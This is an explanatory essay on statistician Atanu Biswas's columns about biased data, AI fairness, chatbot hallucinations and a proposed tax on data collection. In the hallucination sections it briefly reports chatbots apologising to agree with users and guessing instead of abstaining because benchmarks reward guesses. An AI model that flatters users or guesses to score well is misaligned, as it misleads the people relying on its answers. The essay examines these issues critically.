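# Atanu Biswas on algorithmic bias, data quality and privacy in AI systems

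## Who is Atanu Biswas, and how does he reason about data?

Atanu Biswas is an Indian statistician and a professor at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata. He also writes newspaper columns for The Tribune, The Hindu and Business Standard, often about data, prediction and artificial intelligence. His author page at The Tribune, *Atanu Biswas*, lists columns on false statements made by generative AI, a tax on data collection, and data sovereignty, the principle that data fall under the laws of the country they come from. The first research topic on his Indian Statistical Institute page, last updated in 2009, is adaptive designs for clinical trials, in which researchers change the plan of a trial as results come in. According to *Prof Atanu Biswas*, his profile in the Indian researcher database IRINS, he has been a professor since 1998. The profile lists 165 articles, including analyses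 of Covid data.

Atanu Biswas the statistician is easy to confuse with a neurologist of the same name. Business Standard's author page, *Atanu Biswas*, gives the neurologist's biography above a list of columns on Hemingway's Pamplona, Tintin, Taylor Swift's engagement and AI music. But one of the columns listed there, *Satyajit Ray's timeless AI conundrum still echoes in today's world*, of 2 May 2025, ends with a note that its author is professor of statistics at the Indian Statistical Institute. The note at the end of a column is therefore the thing to check before attributing the column to him.

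Most of his statistical columns mention AI briefly or not at all. The Tribune's *Unreliable data inevitably leads to flawed conclusions* gives AI one paragraph, in which he blames biased training data for biased AI. But four lessons about how to reason about data recur in the columns.

### Definitions decide results

In 2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, claimed that 100,000 fewer children were living in poverty than when Labour left office. Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, claimed that 600,000 more were living in poverty under the Conservatives. Biswas takes these claims from *Bad Data*, a 2022 book by Georgina Sturge, a statistician at the House of Commons Library. According to Sturge, government statistics supported both.

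Biswas attributes the politicians' conflicting claims to disagreement about what poverty is. He doesn't work through an example, but two poverty lines are enough to produce such a conflict. British statisticians publish a relative line, at 60% of the current median income, and an absolute line, which they fix at 60% of the median in some past year and raise only with prices. Suppose both lines start at £300 a week, and the median then rises from £500 to £600 while prices stay the same. The absolute line stays at £300, and the relative line rises to £360. If one family's income goes from £290 to £320 and another's from £310 to £340, the number of poor families falls from one to none by the absolute line but rises from one to two by the relative line, even though both families have more money. Each politician can therefore quote a correct number.

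The GDP examples in the same column are larger. When a statistical office rebases GDP, it moves the reference year forward and updates its account of which industries make up the economy. In 2010, Ghana moved its base year from 1993 to 2006, which raised its GDP by 60% on paper and turned it from a low-income country into a lower-middle-income one. Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% in 2014 and overtook South Africa's. Biswas writes that all this happened "without any additional economic action".

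He calls these jumps growth, which is the wrong word, because much of the activity already existed and statisticians had only started counting it. The difference matters because the Johnson and Starmer examples could suggest to a reader that one definition is as good as another, whereas Ghana's newer base year gave a better picture of Ghana. It would be a mistake to compare a figure from before the change with one from after it and call the difference progress. Biswas's unemployment example shows the same problem. Britain's Office for National Statistics has noted nine "significant" changes in how the country counts the unemployed, and Sturge concludes that nobody can compare the series over time.

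### An average hides variation

Biswas once judged a debating competition with two other people. The final ranking, based on the sum of all three judges' marks, matched his own, which surprised the other two. In *The significance of variability in data-based estimates*, published in The Tribune, he explains that this happened because his marks ranged from 5 to 95, while theirs typically stayed between 60 and 65.

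Three invented contestants show how it works. Biswas likes Asha best and Chitra least, and the other two judges think the reverse.

| Contestant | Biswas | Second judge | Third judge | Sum of marks | Sum after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 95 | 61 | 61 | 217 | 63.1 |
| Bimal | 50 | 63 | 63 | 176 | 64.1 |
| Chitra | 5 | 65 | 65 | 135 | 65.1 |

Two of the three judges put Chitra first, but her total is the lowest, 82 marks behind Asha's. Those two judges each placed her 4 marks above Asha, while Biswas placed her 90 below. His remedy is to divide each judge's marks by a measure of their variability before adding them. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a mark from that judge's mean, is 45 for Biswas and 2 for each of the others. After the division, every judge separates first place from last by two units, so the two who prefer Chitra outweigh Biswas and she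 wins.

Biswas doesn't discuss a weakness of this remedy, which is that it treats the spread of a judge's marks as a habit of the judge. Perhaps the contestants really did differ enormously, and the other two judges could hardly tell them apart. In that case, scaling makes a hesitant difference of a few marks look like a firm preference. Whether to scale depends on why the marks vary, which we can't tell from the marks alone.

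Biswas applies the same thought to national income, where an average per head does not show how much the richest hold, and to medicine. In 1982 doctors diagnosed the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould with abdominal mesothelioma, a cancer with a median survival of eight months. Half of all patients outlive the median, and it does not limit how much longer they live. Gould reasoned that the distribution had a long right tail and that his youth, early diagnosis and good care could put him in it, and he lived another twenty years.

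### Honest analysts can disagree over the same data

Before the 2016 US presidential election, The Upshot, a New York Times site, and Siena College surveyed 867 prospective voters in Florida. The Upshot's own analysis put Hillary Clinton one point ahead of Donald Trump. The Upshot then sent the raw data to four reputable pollsters. As Biswas recounts in The Tribune, three of them had Clinton ahead, by 4, 3 and 1 points, and the fourth had Trump ahead by 1. They all used the same respondents, so sampling error explains none of the differences between their results.

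The estimates differed in their weighting. If registered Democrats make up 45% of a sample but only 40% of the electorate, an analyst can count each of them as 0.89 of a person. But an analyst can also weight by age, race, education, region, past turnout and much else, and has to guess who will vote. In *Trump +1 in Florida*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2016), who worked on the estimate that had Trump ahead, traced most of the difference to his team's decision to adjust for party registration. They did this because the sample held more registered Democrats than they expected among Florida's voters.

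Biswas calls the four predictions "wildly different". Gelman thought the spread was smaller than it looked, since a five-point range in the lead corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points, and of only about one point in either candidate's share. Biswas also leaves out what followed. Trump won Florida by a little over a point, and just after the election Gelman (2016) judged that the registration adjustment accounted for most of the shift from the other estimates. He half regretted having discounted it as a single poll. One poll is weak evidence for a method, but some of the honest answers were better than others, and the team with the best one had given its reason beforehand.

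In another of Biswas's examples, analysts disagreed partly because they defined terms differently. Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Same data, different conclusions*, asked independent analysts whether scientists' gender and professional status affected how much they talked in group discussions. The data came from Edge, an online forum for academics, and covered 1996 to 2014, according to ESMT Berlin, the lead researcher's business school. The analysts could choose their own measures, so status might mean job title, citation counts or the rank of a university. After the organisers excluded analyses with errors or missing code, 29 remained, and some found statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Statistical choices, such as which other variables to control for, did not explain all of the spread in results, and the choice of measures explained part of the rest.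 Schweinsberg and colleagues point out that registering a plan in advance would not have prevented this, because different analysts would register different plans.

Biswas was writing about people, but researchers have since repeated the exercise with AI agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents study ten years of trading in one American stock-market fund and determine whether trading volume had gone up or down. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both could be right because the fund's price had climbed over the decade, so fewer shares could be worth more money. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers.

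In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told some AI agents that a hypothesis was implausible and others to look for support for it. Across nearly 5,000 runs, the share in which the agent judged the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions, depending on the dataset. Instructions shifted the results even among runs that a separate AI auditor had passed as sound. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence the conclusion, and a reader who sees only the finished analysis may be unable to tell.

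Biswas reports one proposed remedy, putting many analysts on the same question, but he sounds unconvinced: "Sort of taking an average?" Gao and Xiao's results give his doubt some support. Written reviews from other agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. It shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they copied those reports.

### Knowledge of the setting can rescue bad data

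Biswas puts more faith in knowledge of the subject. He argues that any analysis should rest on an understanding of what causes what, and he wants statisticians to work with people who know the field. His best example dates from 1947, when refugees crowded into protected sites in Delhi during the violence around Partition. The government was paying contractors to feed the refugees but did not know how many there were. Statisticians could not go in and count them. They had the contractors' bills for rice, pulses and salt, but had good reason to distrust those bills.

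The statisticians knew from consumption surveys roughly how much of each food a person eats in a day, so they could estimate the number of people from each bill. With invented figures, 8,000 kg of rice at 400 g a head implies 20,000 refugees, 1,200 kg of pulses at 80 g implies 15,000, and 100 kg of salt at 10 g implies 10,000. The statisticians used the salt figure because salt was so cheap that a contractor gained little by padding the bill, whereas rice was expensive enough to make overstating it profitable. An analyst who didn't know the setting might have averaged the three estimates and got 15,000.

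The method worked because the analysts knew the direction of the error and who profited from it. It would probably not have worked twice on contractors who had heard about it. Biswas tells another Delhi story, perhaps a legend, about a reward for dead cobras that led people to breed them. He also repeats Sturge's complaint that the officials responsible for reducing crime in Britain also record it. In each case, the people who supply the numbers have a stake in them.

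### Sampling error and systematic error

Padded bills are an example of systematic error, which pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and the population, which shrinks as the sample grows. A poll's margin of error, usually quoted at the 95% level, accounts only for sampling error.

The familiar three-point margin of error comes from the standard error of a random sample. If a share *p* of the population supports a candidate, the estimate from a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.5/√*n*. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin is 0.98/√*n*. Setting that to 0.03 gives √*n* ≈ 32.7 and *n* ≈ 1,067. For 800 people the formula gives 3.5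 points, which *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) cites as typical for an election survey of that size. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many people.

Biswas uses this margin to defend the polls of the 2024 US presidential election. In his Tribune column on variability, he cites a final survey with Trump at 47.2% and Kamala Harris at 48.4%. In the election, Trump got 49.9% and Harris 48.4%. On whether the forecast was statistically odd, he writes "Obviously not," because with a margin of three points Trump's share could have reached 50.4%. The correct upper limit is 50.2%, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion because 49.9% is below both figures.

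This is a fair defence of one poll, but it fails for the polls together, because sampling errors largely cancel when many polls are averaged. The average of ten polls of 1,067 people each has a margin of error of just under one point. Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support—again* (2024) compared the final average from the polling site FiveThirtyEight with the count. The average was almost exactly right for Harris and at least three points too low for Trump. The averages in all seven swing states were also too low for him.

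The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, published the fullest figures in its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025). It examined 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign and found them more accurate than those of 2016 and 2020. But they still overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016. Three misses in the same direction are weak evidence of bias by themselves, since three tossed coins all match one time in four, but an average miss of 2.7 points across 611 polls is much harder to attribute to chance.

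Biswas knows this. In The Tribune's *Third time, this time, pollsters underestimated Trump*, he writes that pollsters "wildly underestimated" Trump's vote, which is hard to reconcile with "Obviously not". He explains that the usual margin of error comes from a theory of red and blue balls drawn at random, and that "people don't act like balls". They lie, change their minds or stay at home, and above all they don't answer. The response rate to the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. He argues that if pollsters approach 100,000 voters and a thousand reply, the thousand must differ considerably from the rest.

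"Must" is too strong, because people who answer polls may be unusual in ways that have nothing to do with their vote. But a small difference in response rates between the two candidates' supporters is enough to skew a poll. If 100,000 voters are split evenly, and 1.1% of Harris's supporters answer but only 1.0% of Trump's do, the pollster hears from 550 and 500 people and reports Harris on 52.4%, nearly five points ahead in a tied race. With a million voters and the same response rates, the margin of error falls below one point, but the estimate is still 52.4%.

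To correct that, a pollster needs to know something about the people who did not reply. AAPOR found that the 2024 polls under-represented Republicans in Republican-leaning areas, overstated Hispanic support for Democrats and underestimated how many people who had not voted in 2020 would turn out. Many firms adjusted for how respondents said they had voted in 2020. AAPOR estimated that an ideal version of this adjustment could have cut the error considerably, but the firms' actual results varied.

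## How does he think flawed data makes AI unfair or wrong?

In one paragraph of his Tribune column on official statistics, Biswas writes that AI is not always correct or unbiased, and that bad or biased training data (the text, images or records a model learns from) is "one of the primary reasons". He wants this data vetted for racism, sexism and other discrimination, but thinks AI needs so much of it that a clean result is almost impossible to guarantee.

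He gives no example and doesn't name the other reasons. The claim is right but incomplete. A model trained on the records of managers who preferred men will tend to reproduce that preference. Ten times as many of their records would not remove it, because it is a systematic error. Biswas doesn't explain how someone vetting a dataset would recognise that it was biased. One of his own statistical examples shows how hard that can be.

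### The same records can show bias in either direction

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. There were 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. With that many applicants, the gap is almost ten standard errors wide, which is too large for chance to explain. Yet when statisticians compared admission rates within each department, the gap largely disappeared, and in some departments it reversed.

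Two invented departments show how this can happen.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Department B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Both | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

In this example of Simpson's paradox, women's acceptance rate is five points higher than men's in each department but 19 points lower overall, because most women applied to the department that rejects most applicants.

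In Berkeley's six largest departments, the actual admission rates were 45% for men and 30% for women overall, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*. Women had the higher rate in four of the departments, by as much as 82% to 62% in one, and men were slightly ahead in the other two. The same source then weights each department by its total number of applicants to show how men and women would have fared if they had applied to the same departments in the same proportions, which gives rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

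Biswas uses the Berkeley case as a lesson in statistics, but it also applies to AI. Suppose a developer trains a model on the invented records to predict who will get in. Even though every record is accurate, the model will score women lower than men if the records leave out the department, and slightly higher if they include it.

Someone checking the data therefore has to decide whether to compare applicants within departments, and can't decide that from the numbers. Comparing within departments is the right way to find out whether professors treated men and women differently. But it would hide an earlier unfairness if, say, schools had steered girls away from the mathematics that Department A requires. The choice depends on what caused what, which is where Biswas says an analysis should start.

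### Accurate data does not make every measure of fairness agree

Suppose the vetting succeeds and every record is true. A court uses a tool trained on these records to flag people as likely to reoffend. Half of one group will reoffend, and a fifth of another. For each group, 80% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
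|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will reoffend, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Won't reoffend, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to get a false flag. The general formula comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

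false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

Here *p* is the share of the group that will reoffend. The first group's false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the second's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If precision and detection are the same for both groups, only *p* can make these rates differ.

Better data still helps. If more informative records raised precision and detection to 95%, the two rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%, and the tool would flag far fewer innocent people. But the first rate would remain four times the second as long as the tool flagged any innocent people.

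This arithmetic explains a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. The records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which Chouldechova examined, supported both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also have equal error rates.

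Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false-positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ between the groups, for example by setting a different cut-off for each. Whether that is fair is a moral question that vetting can't settle.

### Bias can enter through the target, the labels and the use

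The COMPAS records also have a flaw that a search for racist content would miss. They show only who got caught, but courts want to know who will commit another crime. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other, the records will show rates of 30% and 20%. A model trained on them will rate the first group as more dangerous, even though no record is false, because the label it learns to predict is arrest rather than crime.

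Bano and Zowghi (2026), writing for Australia's science agency CSIRO, make the objection more generally. They argue that rebalancing a dataset is not enough, because people decide what to collect, how to label it, which safeguards to build and what to do after a complaint. In a review of reported AI incidents, they traced harms to design, development and deployment as well as to training data. Biswas's phrase "one of" allows for these other causes, but the only remedy he proposes deals with the data.

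The order in which an employer presents résumés to a model can also affect its choice. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four language models to pick the stronger of two résumés. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer who submitted applications alphabetically could therefore disadvantage people with particular surnames. In India, where surnames often indicate caste, this might lead to caste bias even without any prejudice in the training data.

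### How much bias do researchers find in current models?

The answer depends heavily on the test. For *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) sent 39,150 prompts to nine language models. In most of the prompts, an Indian technology worker or graduate asks what salary or pay rise to expect, what counter-offer to make or what to charge a client. The researchers kept qualifications and other details the same and changed only one phrase at a time, which gave the person's caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of home town. They measured the gap between two answers as a percentage of their average, so advising one person to expect ₹9 lakh and another ₹11 lakh (a lakh is 100,000) is a 20% gap.

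The average gap was 20.2%, ranging from 8.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, the model developed in India. For most models, the type of home town made the largest difference, ahead of caste and gender.

The 20.2% figure ignores direction, so a model that favoured a caste in one prompt and penalised it in the next could have a large average gap without favouring anyone consistently. Nair and colleagues checked for this with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the ranking of groups shows no agreement from prompt to prompt and 1 if it never changes. The highest average was 0.344, for Claude Opus 4.7 with prompts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Sarvam 105B, which had the largest gaps, was among the least consistent. The rankings agreed more than chance would explain, so some of the bias is systematic, but much of the 20.2% is probably instability, which still disadvantages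 the person who gets the low number.

Tests with names have found much less. Roy and colleagues made 80 versions of each résumé, some with surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and some with other surnames. They found no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Some pairs did differ alarmingly. After they removed two required qualifications from an IT résumé, one model's score fell from 85 to 55 for "Pooja Nadar" but only to 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". But they chose these pairs afterwards, and some differences went the other way, so the pairs are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias. *Invisible Filters* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of caste when researchers changed the names on Indian interview transcripts.

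*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Its questions hint at a person's caste through typical traits, and some don't contain enough information to answer. On those, open-weight models had an average caste-bias score of 0.60, where zero means no bias, and caste scored higher than any other characteristic. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored 0.23 and 0.15. When the question contained the answer, the caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14.

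That drop suggests one way to reconcile the findings. A model may rely on caste stereotypes when a question has no answer, but less so when a full résumé gives it other information to use. Salary advice may fall in between, since no single figure is correct.

The evidence on gender complicates a simple version of Biswas's claim. In a 2025 experiment with 300 candidate profiles for software jobs, Bano and Zowghi found that GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot favoured men, especially for senior roles. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a widespread pattern of models scoring women higher, and suggests that the direction may depend on how the task and the job advertisement are worded. Decades of records in which men got most of the senior jobs are unlikely to have produced a preference for women. That preference may come from developers' later efforts to train sexism out of the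 models.

### Why chatbots invent facts

Biswas also blames bad data for AI that is simply wrong. In *How generative AI is beset by hallucinations*, written in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, he recalls asking it for the four best-known living Bengali novelists. The answer included Subodh Ghosh, who died in 1980, and Sunil Gangopadhyay, who died in 2012. This is a hallucination, a fluent but false or invented statement by a generative AI model.

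To explain such errors, he imagines asking an AI for the capital of California. The AI assigns a probability to each possible answer, perhaps 82.3% to Sacramento, 2.4% to "California" and 1.9% to Los Angeles, and gives the most likely one. This is a reasonable sketch, but he then writes that the AI is searching a database, and that it hallucinates when it finds it "difficult to properly search".

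A basic chatbot has no database of facts to search. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next word of a text. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that this procedure is designed to produce probable text, which is often but not always true. Developers can add a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and puts them into the prompt. The 2023 column treats this added step as the way the model itself works.

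Chatbots often pick the next word at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. By Biswas's figures, and assuming only the most likely answer is correct, a chatbot that did this would name the wrong capital nearly 18% of the time, even though no search had failed.

His account of the technology is also inaccurate. He says that this kind of AI typically uses generative adversarial networks (GANs) or variational autoencoders (VAEs), which "only partially rely on neural networks". Both consist of neural networks. In a GAN, one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, while a VAE compresses data and reconstructs it. They are best known for generating images. ChatGPT uses a different design called a transformer, which is the T in GPT.

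Biswas is impressed that ChatGPT "immediately recognised its error" when he pointed it out, but ChatGPT might have apologised just as promptly if he had been wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters, whose judgements developers use to train chatbots, prefer answers that agree with them.

### Would better data stop hallucinations?

Biswas blames AI's errors partly on mistakes and outdated material in the data, but mainly on the pattern-matching algorithm, which he thinks needs much more research. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, also traces errors to a statistical cause, but it shows that a model trained in the usual way would make errors even if its training data contained none.

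Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that produces only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling them apart. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, so a model that hasn't learned the date from its training data can do little better than guess.

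They give a rule of thumb for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The reasoning goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species there, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many facts the data has missed. Curiously for a statistician, Biswas doesn't mention this idea in his column on hallucinations, though the paper that first applied it to language models came out a year after the column.

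A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and abstaining would be better. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring accordingly. Biswas doesn't consider incentives in his column, which is the largest gap in his explanation.

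One benchmark already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the testing company where they work, has since updated it. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

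Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, with 68% of questions answered correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. Its figures imply that it got only about 59% right, but just 5% or so wrong.

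## Should companies be free to gather all the data they can?

Biswas doubts that companies should, and he wonders whether a tax might restrain them. In *Making a case for levying tax on data collection* (The Tribune, some time between 2022 and 2024), he argues that organisations spend too much on gathering and storing data and then often can't use even a small part of it. He compares big data to a full shelf of papers. A senior colleague once advised him to keep only the papers he was sure he would need, because otherwise he would never find the right one.

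Biswas gives waste and error as reasons to discourage data collection. He doesn't mention privacy or AI in the column. He presents the tax as an idea others have raised and never quite endorses it.

Biswas cites a forecast that the world would produce 463 exabytes of data a day by 2025, and equates this to 212,765,957 DVDs. That many DVDs would hold only one exabyte, and 463 exabytes would require about 98.5 billion.

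### More variables, more false alarms

Biswas is referring to spurious correlation, an association between two variables that reflects chance or a third factor rather than a causal link. If a company records 1,000 unrelated facts about each customer, they form 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. A significance test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one unrelated pair in twenty, or about 25,000 false positives. With 2,000 variables there would be nearly 100,000, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of variables.

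Biswas worries about "strong" correlations of this kind, and their strength depends on how many customers the company has. With 100 customers, the strongest chance correlation would probably be around 0.45, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 10,000 customers it would be around 0.05, which no one would call strong. The danger therefore comes from recording many things about few people, and adding people reduces it. Biswas doesn't distinguish between recording more about each person and adding more people, and a tax on the volume of data would apply to both.

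He also writes that statistics is "still in its infancy" on such problems, which understates what his field can already do. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair then counts as correlated only if its p-value, the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong if the variables were unrelated, is below about one in ten million. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real but weak correlations.

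In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a gentler method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* as findings. Suppose 500 of the 499,500 pairs really are related, and strongly enough for any test to detect. The ordinary test flags those 500 and about 24,950 others, so 98% of its findings are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method flags the 500 and about 26 others.

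Biswas's argument is stronger when a third factor causes the correlation. Flu cases and searches for high-school basketball both rise in the American winter. That correlation isn't due to chance, so neither correction removes it, and more data makes it look more certain.

### Why Google Flu Trends failed

Google's engineers encountered the basketball searches themselves when working on Flu Trends, a service launched in 2008 that estimated the spread of flu from Google searches. Biswas attributes the service's failure to people who search for flu-like symptoms when they don't have flu.

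This is unlikely to be the main reason. Google was trying to match figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on doctor visits for *influenza-like* illness, which include many by patients who don't have flu. And if a steady share of the searches came from people with colds, fitting the model to past figures would have allowed for it. The estimates would go wrong only if the relationship between searching and illness changed.

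According to the published post-mortem, the model failed because of the way Google built it and later changes to the company's search engine. The engineers had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. Even if only one in a million matched by chance, about 50 unrelated terms would get through. The engineers removed the basketball searches by hand, but the first version still partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

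They revised the model that year. But in 2011 Google began suggesting further searches to its users, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in "fever" or "cough". Both changes may have increased flu searches even when flu cases had not increased. From August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure.

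The 50 million search terms are a much better example of Biswas's argument about spurious correlations than the one he chose. But the post-mortem contains evidence against him. Google's estimates had an average error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a projection from CDC figures a couple of weeks old. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, a quarter less than that of the CDC projection alone. The searches did hold useful information, which a smaller and more careful dataset could help extract. In *Twitter*, a reply to a comment on their post-mortem, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) wrote that these problems are not inherent to big data.

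### When two million answers are worth 400

A stronger argument for Biswas's scepticism comes from another statistician, Xiao-Li Meng of Harvard, whom he doesn't cite. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that the error in an average taken from any dataset is exactly

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the dataset, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the population's answers. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the dataset. Random sampling keeps *ρ* very close to zero. When people decide whether to reply, even a small *ρ* can cause a large error, because nothing makes it shrink as the population grows.

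Meng then worked out how large a random sample would have the same typical error:

effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

From a large survey of the 2016 US election, he estimated a *ρ* of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, answer a poll with that *ρ*, the effective sample size is 0.01/0.99 × 1/0.000025, or about 400.

In an evenly divided electorate, *ρ* is that large if Trump's supporters are only about a tenth less likely than everyone else to answer. The poll then underestimates Trump's share by 2.5 points, though its margin of error is only 0.06 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

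Covering half the population doesn't solve the problem. If *ρ* is 0.05, an estimate based on answers from 115 million Americans is only about as accurate as one based on 400 random answers. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that the error becomes tiny when a dataset covers something like 99% of the population, but that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with less.

That exception matters for companies. A shop that records every sale has data on the whole population when the question is about its own sales, so it has no sampling problem. Meng's result also concerns averages, whereas many companies gather data to predict what one person will buy or click on, a harder problem that he leaves for another paper. His result is a good reason to distrust a company that generalises from its users to the public, but it doesn't show that the company should have collected less data.

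### What would the tax fall on?

Waste is a weak reason for a tax, because a company that stores useless data pays for the storage and so already has a reason to delete it. Economists usually justify this kind of tax by harm to other people, such as a loss of privacy, but Biswas leaves this out. His claim that storage is too expensive is also hard to reconcile with Bloch and Demange's *Taxation and Privacy Protection on Internet Platforms*, which starts from a steep fall in the cost of collecting and storing data. Cheap storage would explain the hoarding better, since a company loses little by keeping data in case it proves useful.

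Biswas cites two versions of the tax. Saadia Madsbjerg of the Rockefeller Foundation compared data to a car that travels on someone else's roads, and a former Google employee in the film *The Social Dilemma* proposed metering data like water. But gigabytes, unlike litres of water, differ greatly from one another. A tax by volume would fall heavily on an hour of high-definition video, which can fill several gigabytes, and hardly at all on the result of an HIV test, which takes a few bytes.

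The legal scholar Omri Marian makes a similar proposal in *Taxing Data* (2022), but for a different reason. Marian wants to tax the collection and transmission of data, whatever its monetary value, mainly because governments struggle to locate and measure income in a data economy. A government that relied on this revenue would need companies to keep collecting data, which Biswas wants to discourage.

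Bloch and Demange examined how several taxes would affect a monopoly platform. Exploiting more data earns the platform more from each user but drives away users who value their privacy. In the invented example below, the platform has no costs and chooses the level of data collection that leaves it the most money.

| | Light collection | Moderate collection | Heavy collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 88 | 62 |
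| Advertising revenue per user | ₹4 | ₹4 | ₹4 |
| Data resale revenue per user | ₹0 | ₹1 | ₹3 |
| Profit without tax | ₹400 | **₹440** | ₹434 |
| After a 20% tax on profit | ₹320 | **₹352** | ₹347 |
| After a tax of ₹1 per user | ₹300 | ₹352 | **₹372** |
| After a 50% tax on resale revenue | **₹400** | ₹396 | ₹341 |

The profit tax takes the same share of profit from every option, so the most profitable option doesn't change. The tax per user makes each user less valuable, so the platform loses less when some leave and exploits the rest more. Of the taxes that Bloch and Demange considered, the only one that reduced data collection had a higher rate on revenue from reselling data than on revenue from using it once, such as to match an advertisement to the current search.

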